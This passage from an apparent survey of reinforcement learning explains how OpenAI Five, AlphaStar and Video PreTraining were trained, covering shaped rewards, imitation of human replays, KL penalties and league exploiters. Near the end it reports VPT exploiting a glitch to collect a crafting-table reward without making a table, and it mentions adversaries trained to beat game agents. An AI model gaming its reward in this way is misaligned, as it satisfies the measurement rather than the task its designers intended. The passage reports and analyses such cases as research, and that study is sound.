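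Their examples come from the games against OG. In the first game, the team was about to destroy the middle towers, an attack the added networks had predicted 55 seconds earlier. By this point the networks also predicted attacks on towers inside the base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in OG's base, but dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it. Berner and colleagues describe a similar case from the first game, in which all five heroes attacked a tower, but just before it fell, most of them left to chase enemies who had come to save it.

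The predicted chance of winning reached 95% about 18 minutes into the first game, roughly 20 minutes before the end. A team member wrote in the Reddit session that the game still looked even to most of the developers. Before each match, a program used the same predictor to choose the agent's heroes. It calculated the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams and picked the hero with the best worst-case result. The system did aim at winning when choosing heroes, because its developers had programmed it to.

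These results show that the network's memory held information about the next minute or so, but they don't show what the agent was aiming for. The added networks could also predict a hero's death and the destruction of the agent's own buildings, though neither was a goal. A good spectator could predict many of the attacks too, since a team that has just killed three enemies will usually go for a tower. To tell whether the agent had a plan or the situation just made its actions predictable, researchers would need to compare these predictions with ones made from the visible game alone, or change the stored information and see whether the agent's actions changed, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

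Training the win predictions also adjusted the main network slightly, so the developers may have put part of its information about winning there themselves. They could also predict future gold and kills from the same memory, and the value function estimated the total of all the rewards. The network therefore represented both winning and the other rewards, and the predictions do not show which of them it was playing for.

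### A change that raised wins but not rewards

In a rare case, discovered by chance, OpenAI Five got measurably better at winning without earning more reward. While investigating a failed update, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but Berner and colleagues report that its shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe this is why training had not found the improvement. Changing the same numbers in other random directions always made the agent worse, and they do not know why setting them to zero helped.

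An agent that wins 55% of its matches earns an average of only 5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.5 per match from the reward for winning, before discounting. A small loss of other rewards could cancel this, so training only weakly favored the agent that won more often. This is the clearest sign that the rewards kept OpenAI Five from playing purely to win, but it doesn't show what the trained agent pursued.

In ordinary play, winning and collecting rewards were almost the same goal, because OpenAI Five earned rewards for winning and for destroying towers, and the enemy's reward was subtracted from its own. A direct test would put the trained agent in a match it could finish at once, against opponents too weak to recover, and record whether it destroyed the enemy's ancient or kept farming. Neither study reports such a test.

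## AlphaStar: human replays and a league of opponents

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players each begin with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the match. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, whose different units call for different strategies. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must send scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing.

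DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019. OpenAI Five had begun with random play and many rewards for intermediate events, but AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match, and most of its extra guidance came from records of human games. DeepMind also trained it against a league of opponents, some of which were included only to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

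### Why new strategies lose at first

At each step AlphaStar chooses a type of action from several hundred, the units that will carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again. These choices combine into about 10²⁶ possible actions. The network makes each choice based on the ones before it, so it never has to list all the combinations. Many combinations also have almost the same effect, but the game still leaves an enormous amount to explore. *Learning to Play* cites an estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states for real-time strategy games.

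A good new strategy usually loses until the agent has learned to carry it out well. This is a bigger problem for training AlphaStar than the length of a match. AlphaStar looks at the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so it makes about 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute match, far fewer than the 20,000 in a Dota 2 match.

Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will do worse than before. Suppose it wins 50% of its games with ground units and 5% of its first games with aircraft. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected results are 0 and −0.9, so training makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, even if it would win 60% of its games with them after enough practice. If it needs 10,000 games of practice with aircraft and tries them in one game out of a hundred, it has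 to play a million games, and training keeps reducing how often it tries them during those games. Random variation in the agent's actions is very unlikely to help, because it would have to produce thousands of well-chosen actions in a row.

The 2017 paper *StarCraft II* introduced the software researchers use to connect agents to the game. It reports that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

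### Four uses of human replays

DeepMind first used human games for behavioral cloning, training one network for each race to predict every action in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. The researchers then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players with very high ratings. In Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, this second step raised the win rate against the built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. The cloned agents could build every unit in the game, so AlphaStar began reinforcement learning with some ability to use aircraft.

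Throughout reinforcement learning, DeepMind also used a KL penalty to hold AlphaStar close to the cloned policy. If μ is the cloned policy and π the current one, the divergence between them can take the form

KL(μ‖π) = Σₐ μ(a) log( μ(a) / π(a) )

Suppose people in a certain position build aircraft 5% of the time. If the agent lowers this probability to 1%, the divergence is about 0.04. At 0.1% it is about 0.15, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the agent from giving up an option completely, even one that has been losing.

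The third use was a summary of a human player's strategy, called z, which the network received as an additional input. It has two parts, z = (b, c). The first, b = (b₁, …, b₂₀), lists the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in order. The second, c, records which units, buildings, upgrades and special effects appeared at any time in the game, with cⱼ = 1 if item j appeared and 0 if it did not. The policy then has the form

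π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

where sₜ contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. During cloning, z came from the same replay as the actions, so the network learned how people play when they follow a given plan. In 10% of cases the researchers set z to zero, so that the network would also learn to play without a plan.

Finally, the main agents received rewards for following a z drawn at random from the replays. If b̂ and ĉ describe what the agent actually built, these rewards are, apart from scaling,

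r_order = −edit(b, b̂)  and  r_items = −Σⱼ |cⱼ − ĉⱼ|

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. If the plan is worker, worker, barracks, factory and the agent builds worker, barracks, factory, the distance is 1, because one worker is missing. Comparing the lists position by position would give three errors. The second formula is the Hamming distance, the number of items on which the two records differ. An agent that builds tanks instead of the planned aircraft has a distance of 2, because the records differ on both tanks and aircraft.

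These rewards deal directly with the aircraft problem. When z comes from a game in which a person built aircraft, the agent earns something for building them even while it is still losing with them, so it keeps practicing. Each type of reward was active only 25% of the time and had its own value function, which kept it separate from the reward for the match result,

r_T = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss

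where T is the last step. Unlike OpenAI with OpenAI Five, DeepMind did not discount this reward, so a win counted in full from the first action of the match.

### Learning from a distant result

AlphaStar received only one result per match, so it depended heavily on its value function to judge individual actions. During training, the value function also received information from the opponent's side of the game. The policy never used this information, so the finished agent could play without it. Much of what decides a match is hidden from the player, and a value function without that information will attribute events to actions that did not cause them. In a test against fixed opponents, agents whose value function used both sides' information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function used only their own side's.

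The researchers also added a rule they called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO, to give credit for good play that a later mistake had wasted. It replaces the usual return with

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁), and otherwise Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

UPGO calculates an action's return by following the match forward for as long as each next action was at least as good as the agent's average choice. At the first worse action, it stops and uses the value estimate for the position just before that action. Suppose an attack takes the estimated result from 0 to 0.2, the next action takes it to 0.5, and then a blunder drops it to −0.3 and loses the match. UPGO gives the attack a return of 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it. A return based on the final result would have been −1. UPGO raised the average win rate in the same kind of test from 73% to 82%.

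### What happened without the replays

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the human data by adding its uses one at a time. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings and those of the game's built-in bots, on a scale where a bot that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
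| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Cloned agent, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the cloned agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its rewards as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up well below the weakest built-in bot shown. Even when it started from the cloned agent, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the agent's rating if nothing held it close to human play, compared with 464 with the KL penalty. This gap would be expected if, without the penalty, the agent quickly abandons most of the strategies it has copied and concentrates on the few that win soonest.

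The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. It used one map, only matches between Protoss players, and no exploiters (opponents trained to find weaknesses). It ran for 10¹⁰ steps, which would take about 2.3 days at the full run's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The full run lasted 44 days. The agents used to measure the ratings were trained starting from human replays, so the ratings may favor agents that have learned from human play.

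DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post published with the paper in October, goes further and claims that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. That may be right, but it is a prediction about long training runs, and the experiment was short. OpenAI Five did learn without imitating human games, though with help from shaped rewards and scripts.

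Another test supports the explanation that agents settle too early on whatever is easiest to improve. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, to keep its speed comparable with a person's. Halving this limit barely changed its rating, but removing it lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392. The researchers suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training getting better at controlling individual units and less learning different strategies.

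### Going around in circles

Self-play has another problem in StarCraft II, because strategies can beat each other in a circle. DeepMind explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent trains only against its latest version, and that version plays rock, it learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. StarCraft II units have strengths and weaknesses that form similar circles.

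One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent faces all its past versions equally often. If rock, paper and scissors are equally common among them, no single choice has an advantage and the agent has no reason to keep switching. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in these games is a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. But after a long training run most past versions are weak, and an agent that beats them nearly every time learns little from playing them.

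AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses a past opponent B for agent A with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where x_B is the share of games in which A beats B. The function f decides which opponents matter. One version, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favors the hardest opponents. Another, f(x) = x(1 − x), favors those of about the agent's own strength, whose games are the most informative. The table works out both for three opponents, with p = 2.

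| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Chance under fictitious self-play | Chance with (1 − x)² | Chance with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% | 36% |

By default, AlphaStar used the version that favors the hardest opponents. An agent trained to raise its average win rate could ignore a rare strategy that always beats it. With this version, the agent keeps facing such a strategy until it learns a counter.

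### Main agents and exploiters

The league contained 12 agents in training at a time, and frozen copies of them, which Vinyals and colleagues call players. It ended up with almost 900 players after 44 days. The agents had three different roles:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The rest were usually against earlier main agents they had forgotten how to beat and against past main exploiters.
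- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents. When an exploiter could beat all three in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the system added a copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the cloned policy.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. After saving a copy, the system reset them with a probability of 25%.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows what an exploiter does. Suppose a main agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An exploiter that always plays paper wins 40% of its games and loses 30%. Anyone who notices the pattern can beat it with scissors, but training against it makes the main agent play rock less often. After a reset, the next exploiter starts again from human play, so it may find a different weakness.

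Two sets of experiments, again using Protoss matches on one map, measured what these parts contributed. The first compared ways of choosing opponents and used no exploiters.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by priority | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half past versions by priority | 1,540 | 71% |

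Agents trained by plain self-play reached a rating almost as high as those trained with the mixture, but they lost the ability to beat some of their predecessors. A single rating doesn't show this weakness because it averages over many opponents.

In the second set, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also let the leagues compete as groups, with each side choosing its least exploitable mixture of players. The same additions raised the score in these contests from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Exploiters therefore improved the main agents' strength, and improved the range of strategies in the league even more.

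Across the full league, the researchers counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which three players each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About three million cycles involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 were among main agents alone. The newest main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were making progress.

These benefits may depend on the size of the league. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent project, trained a smaller league with one main agent and four exploiters. The agent improved steadily, but the league's strategies remained weaker and much less varied than the researchers had hoped.

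### Results against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which gives every player a matchmaking rating (MMR). The cloned agents had an average MMR of 3,699, which was higher than 84% of ranked players. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

| Race | Games won | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
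| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players. A professional player had approved the conditions under which the agents played. They saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and had limits on how fast they could act.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. KataGo's losses to a weak adversary trained specifically to beat it show why this matters.

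A league does not remove this danger. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in a different two-player game. It froze a league-trained agent and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The new opponent succeeded in about 94% of games, even though the league had made the agent more robust than ordinary training did. Nobody has published the same test on the final AlphaStar agents.

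### What the agents tried to achieve

DeepMind gave the final agents no z when they played on Battle.net, so they had no instruction to follow any particular plan. During training, a main agent with a z earned rewards for following the human plan z described as well as for winning. Without one, the same network was free to choose its strategy.

But the KL penalty did not depend on z, and its effect showed in how AlphaStar played. In ten matches in December 2018, an early version averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals it played. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of those matches, attributes the lower rate partly to the agent's training on replays. The later version could select any set of units anywhere on the map and, outside the camera's view, aim more precisely than a person could. Vinyals and colleagues write that in practice it does not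 seem to use these advantages, "because of the human prior".

An agent rewarded only for winning would use these abilities once it had learned how they help. AlphaStar may not have used them because the penalty outweighed a small gain in its chance of winning. Equally, it may never have explored far enough from human play to discover the gain. In either case, its way of playing came partly from the people it had imitated.

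AlphaStar did not copy human players in everything. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, lists choices in the early matches that professionals would question, such as building more workers than the base seemed to need and damaging its own army with its own weapons. DeepMind presents the extra workers as a strategy, discovered in the league, for building a stronger economy. Damaging its own army is more likely a mistake, since it neither matches human habit nor helps to win.

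A main exploiter was rewarded for beating the main agents, and nothing in its training signal rewarded it for helping them. DeepMind writes that exploiters focus on helping the main agent grow stronger by exposing its flaws, which describes the designers' purpose. The main agents benefited because of how DeepMind had arranged the league. Both kinds of agent were rewarded for winning, but the exploiter learned a narrow trick while the main agent developed broad skill because they faced different opponents.

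The choice of opponents shaped the main agents too. Early in the 2018 league, agents favored risky surprise attacks in the first minutes of a match. Later agents learned to defend against these and shifted to slower strategies, such as building an economy. The reward had not changed, and the shift doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in how strongly the agents pursued winning, since each strategy was a good way to win against the opponents of its time.

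The professionals had little chance to find weaknesses of this kind in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat both Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. According to TL.net, they faced several different AlphaStar agents, so a trick that worked in one game might not have worked in the next. TLO was also playing a race he does not normally play professionally.

In an exhibition game in January 2019, MaNa beat a new prototype that had to use the camera. The prototype had trained for only seven days, but its type of agent had exceeded 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal scale, which was higher than MaNa's rating. One game can't show that the rating was wrong, but it does show that an agent could do very well inside the league and still lose to a person, whose play might not resemble anything the league had produced. Like KataGo's defeats, MaNa's win is better evidence that the agent lacked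 some skill than that it had a goal other than winning.

### Learning from replays alone

AlphaStar's results don't show how good an agent could become by learning from human games without self-play. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues tested this in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), using about 1.4 million replays with more than 30 years of play in total. Their agents learned only from the replays and played games only to measure how good they had become.

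Imitation produced a competent player, but most of the further improvement came from playing games. On a scale where the strongest built-in bot that follows the rules is rated 1,000, plain cloning reached 1,380. Further training on games won by the best players raised this to 1,485. The best of these agents, which added a search guided by a learned model of the game, reached 1,578. The final version of AlphaStar was rated 2,968, although it used several orders of magnitude more computing power and had a separate network for each race.

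Agents did worse when they were trained only on the best human games from the start. Those trained to imitate all the replays won 84% of their games against the built-in bot, while those trained only on wins by top players won 51%, because there were far fewer of those replays. The best results came from training first on all the replays and then on the best ones, as AlphaStar had done.

Attempts to improve on the human players with reinforcement learning, still without new games, often failed completely. Agents trained with Q-learning never beat the built-in bot. When the researchers used search to produce training targets, as MuZero does, the policy soon narrowed to a few actions whose value the agent greatly overestimated. In ordinary training, an agent corrects such an overestimate by trying the action and losing, but a fixed set of replays contains almost no results for actions that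 people rarely took. The successful agents avoided this problem by estimating how well human players do from each position and keeping those estimates fixed while they improved the policy.

### Later leagues and agents without replays

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the league's exploiters specific goals, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters were free to find any way to win. Their agent, ROA-Star, also learns to model what its opponent is doing, which helps it adapt faster. The researchers report that it is stronger than AlphaStar and used orders of magnitude less computing power. It also won more than half of its games against top human players, who were allowed to face it repeatedly. This comes closer to the test that DeepMind left out, but the players had far fewer games in which to find a weakness than a trained adversary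 would.

Attempts to train agents without replays have mostly relied on some other kind of prior knowledge. Vinyals and colleagues note that some earlier agents learned the full game by choosing among high-level actions that their developers wrote by hand. Such actions shorten the sequence an agent has to discover. If one command builds an airfield and fills it with aircraft, even random play will sometimes produce an air attack.

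Another way to avoid replays is to have a language model choose strategies during the match, through a text interface that leaves out the detailed control of units. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) observes that existing agents of this type did not learn from their own games in any structured way.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, instead asked coding agents (language models that write and run software) to write a program that plays StarCraft II. The agents received a description of the game, its raw interface and an empty file, and could play unlimited test matches. The finished program had to win without calling the language model. The researchers tested each program in 16 matches on unseen maps and starting conditions.

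Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won 59% of matches on average against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. They won no matches against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 matches against that opponent. In one session, a coding agent noticed that its program had won only just before the time limit. It found that the program had no record of where the enemy's remaining buildings were and its army was wandering around the map. The agent added a systematic search, and the program won the same match in about a third of the time.

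This kind of learning largely avoids the problem with aircraft. A coding agent can write a complete plan for building and using them before it plays a match, and if the plan fails, it can look for the cause instead of just making aircraft less likely. But it starts with what a language model has already learned from human writing about programming, and probably about StarCraft. Huang and Xiao tested the programs only against built-in opponents, so their results don't show whether such a program could compete with AlphaStar or a professional player.

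## Video PreTraining: human video as the route to a diamond pickaxe

AlphaStar could imitate people because StarCraft II replays record every command a player gives. Minecraft players have posted many thousands of hours of video online, but these videos show only the screen, not the keys pressed. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) method works out the missing actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used it to train the first agent reported to craft a diamond pickaxe.

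### From a log to a diamond pickaxe

Minecraft puts the player in a landscape made of blocks, with no set goal. In survival mode, the player starts with nothing and has to gather or make everything. To make a diamond pickaxe, the player first hits a tree until it yields logs. The player turns the logs into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table, both of which are needed for all the tools. A wooden pickaxe breaks stone into cobblestone, which the player uses to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The player mines iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts it into ingots in the furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, the first of these tools that can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks then make the diamond pickaxe. Diamonds lie deep underground, among lava and enemies, and a player who dies drops everything.

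Skilled players typically need 50 seconds to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. When OpenAI asked skilled players to make a diamond pickaxe, fewer than half managed it in 20 minutes.

In self-play, a beginner faces an opponent of similar skill, but Minecraft does not get easier for a weaker player. A tree takes the same number of blows to chop and diamonds are just as deep, whatever the player's skill.

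The controls make the first steps even harder. VPT's agent receives the screen image, shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels, and chooses key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. To craft something, it has to open a menu and drag items into the right slots. Getting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a player stood facing a tree and pressed the attack button at random half the time, getting the first log would take an average of about 3.7 billion years.

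### The MineRL competitions

Before VPT, the main test of this problem was MineRL, an annual competition to train an agent that could find a diamond within 15 minutes. Its controls were simpler than the real ones, since a single command crafted an item. Agents also earned a reward for each new item, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), no team obtained a diamond in the first year, though the best one got close to the end of the list of rewarded items.

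*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the first successes, which came in the competition's third year and only in a new track without restrictions. The winning team trained its agent with reinforcement learning alone, but gave it 20 hand-designed actions and a more elaborate reward. The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The runner-up wrote almost the whole sequence by hand and used a learning algorithm only for chopping trees.

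The main track's rules banned hand-written behavior and limited training to eight million steps, about 450 full episodes. Many of those agents got stuck at the wooden pickaxe. To make one, an agent must put down the crafting table, face it and give the right command, which it needs to do only once per episode. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that agents struggle to learn such a rare event even with an immediate reward, whereas a programmer can handle crafting with a single if-then statement.

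### Labeling 70,000 hours of video

VPT's training has six stages:

1. Contractors played Minecraft for $20 an hour while a program recorded the video, their key presses and their mouse movements.
2. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's actions from the video.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept 70,000, after removing other game modes and pictures with logos or the player's face.
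4. The inverse dynamics model labeled every frame of these videos with an action.
5. The researchers trained a policy to predict the labeled actions. This is behavioral cloning, and they call the result the foundation model.
6. They fine-tuned the policy, first on videos of the opening minutes of a game and then by reinforcement learning.

The method depends on the second stage being much easier than the fifth. The inverse dynamics model sees frames from both before and after an action. If the later frames show a block cracking, the player was attacking. A policy sees only past frames, so it must predict whether a person standing near a tree is about to chop it or walk past. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. It got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on.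 Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well as the 1,962 hours used.

The cloned policy π minimizes

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where oₜ is the picture at step t and aₜ is the inferred action. The loss for a step is 0.69 if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. Imitating every frame caused an unexpected problem. People do nothing 35% of the time, for instance while they wait or think, and early versions of the policy often did nothing 95% of the time. The researchers therefore removed idle frames from the data.

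The foundation model learned to chop trees, swim, hunt animals, raid village chests and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. However, it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further behavioral cloning on about 3,000 hours of early-game video multiplied this rate by 2.5. Behavioral cloning on recordings of contractors building a house multiplied it by 213, and the model also learned to make stone tools.

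Even so, the researchers chose the early-game model as the starting point for reinforcement learning. In a preliminary comparison, the house-building model improved faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron.

### A reward for every item

The task was to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes in a new world. The researchers worked backwards from the pickaxe to list the items a person would gather on the way, and rewarded the agent for each one.

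| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded | Most the agent can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
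| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | No limit | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | No limit | No limit |

An agent that collects everything on the list and makes one diamond pickaxe from three diamonds earns 40 points, 8 of them for the pickaxe. The best agent earned about 25 points per episode and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Assuming one pickaxe per success, pickaxes contributed an average of 0.2 points per episode, less than 1% of the agent's reward.

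Discounting reduced the pickaxe's influence further. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999, which halves a reward's weight for every 35 seconds of delay. At the start of an episode, a pickaxe three minutes away is worth about 0.2 points, and one ten minutes away about 0.00005. The incentive to chop the first tree therefore came mostly from the rewards for the wood and the next few items.

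Baker and colleagues also call these rewards deceptive. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to make a wooden pickaxe, then dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe. People usually pick up the table before digging, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the policy cloned from human play with often overcoming this kind of trap.

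### Keeping skills until they pay off

The foundation model trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had a latent ability to do it. Reinforcement learning could not reward that ability until the agent had a furnace, fuel and ore. Before that, every update that made the network better at chopping trees could damage its ability to smelt, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty, as DeepMind had done for AlphaStar:

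L = ρ · KL(π₀, π)

Here π₀ is the frozen cloned policy, π is the policy in training and ρ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus, so an agent with no reason to prefer any action acts like a person instead of at random. A strong penalty stopped the agent from pursuing the reward and a weak one did not protect its skills, so the researchers started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. After 4,000 rounds it had fallen to about 0.03.

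Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items that the early-game model could already make. This run also used a lower learning rate, because the agent did not even learn to collect logs at the normal one. The researchers had tried five rates and kept the best, so the lower rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they ran each experiment only once.

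Later work supports their explanation. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent tends to get worse in the parts of a game that it does not reach early in fine-tuning. In the dungeon game NetHack, methods that preserve old skills helped raise the best score for a neural network from 5,000 to over 10,000. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) reports that VPT still needed the penalty when most of its weights were frozen.

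### Three starting points

The main experiments used the same rewards but started from different policies. Each ran for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 27 years of play.

| Initial policy | Average reward at the end | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
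| Early-game model | About 25 | Every item, including the diamond pickaxe |

Human video therefore made the difference between almost no reward and a diamond pickaxe, at least with these controls and this amount of training. The foundation model could mine the ore and build the furnace, but it still failed to learn smelting even though an ingot would have earned a reward. The cloned policy probably smelted iron too rarely for the agent to discover it.

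VPT's result depended on both the videos and the milestone rewards. The researchers did not train an agent with a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone, but such an agent would almost certainly have failed. The early-game model could not make even a wooden pickaxe before reinforcement learning, so it would have received no reward.

Baker and colleagues compared the best agent with people who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe. The figures are the share of ten-minute episodes in which the agent or person obtained the item.

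| Item | Best agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent found diamonds about as often as MineRL's 2021 winner, but in less time and without hand-designed actions. It fell behind people at the last step. Four in five people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so in about one in eight of the episodes where it found a diamond. The agent probably lacked practice, as with MineRL's wooden pickaxes, because it seldom had three diamonds and enough time left to use them. The reward cannot explain the gap, because turning three diamonds into a pickaxe takes seconds and earns 8 points.

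### Habits that survived and habits that did not

After fine-tuning, the agent still used many human techniques. It explored caves, dug in efficient patterns, returned to crafting tables it had placed and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Most of the human habits it lost did not help it earn rewards. The designers rewarded coal because it is a good fuel, and torches because they provide light and keep enemies from appearing. But the agent was rewarded for obtaining these items, not for using them, and it rarely burned coal to smelt iron or placed a torch.

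The agent also rarely collected the spare logs, although the first eight all earned points. Skipping them was probably consistent with maximizing reward. Chopping a log takes three seconds and earns 0.125 points, or about 0.04 points a second, which is about the same as the agent's average over a whole episode (25 points in 600 seconds). Walking to the tree takes more time, so a spare log was hardly worth the delay.

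If each plank had been worth as much as a crafting table, the agent might have concentrated on planks and neglected the table. Dividing the reward for each item by its quantity limit avoided this. The limit also meant that planks after the twentieth earned nothing, so the agent could not earn points forever from one easy item as the racing boat did.

An agent may still earn a reward without producing the item. *AI Finds A Way* describes a glitch that VPT exploited to trigger the reward for a crafting table without spending the materials or getting a usable table. The glitch did not help VPT make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table.

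The designers set no limit on how many diamonds and diamond pickaxes could earn reward, so that the agent would continue after its first success. Each further pickaxe is worth 16 points including its diamonds, while everything on the list before the first diamond is worth 24 in total. The best policy under this reward would spend any remaining time making more pickaxes than a player could use. The published success rate counts episodes with a diamond pickaxe, so it doesn't show how often the agent made a second.

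### A goal or a routine

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied the tuned agent in altered situations. In a normal episode, the agent goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and works through the list. *GROOT* (2023) likewise reports that the agent starts by looking for trees wherever it is placed.

The agent's memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, while a successful run takes three to ten minutes. It therefore has to infer its current stage from the screen and the last few seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that it relies mostly on the latest three or four frames, plus a few earlier ones that may mark a completed step, such as those showing the message that appears after it makes a stone pickaxe. When they erased its memory at every step, it could barely chop one log and never crafted anything. Such an agent can reach a diamond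 pickaxe without representing the pickaxe as a goal, as long as each stage prompts the next.

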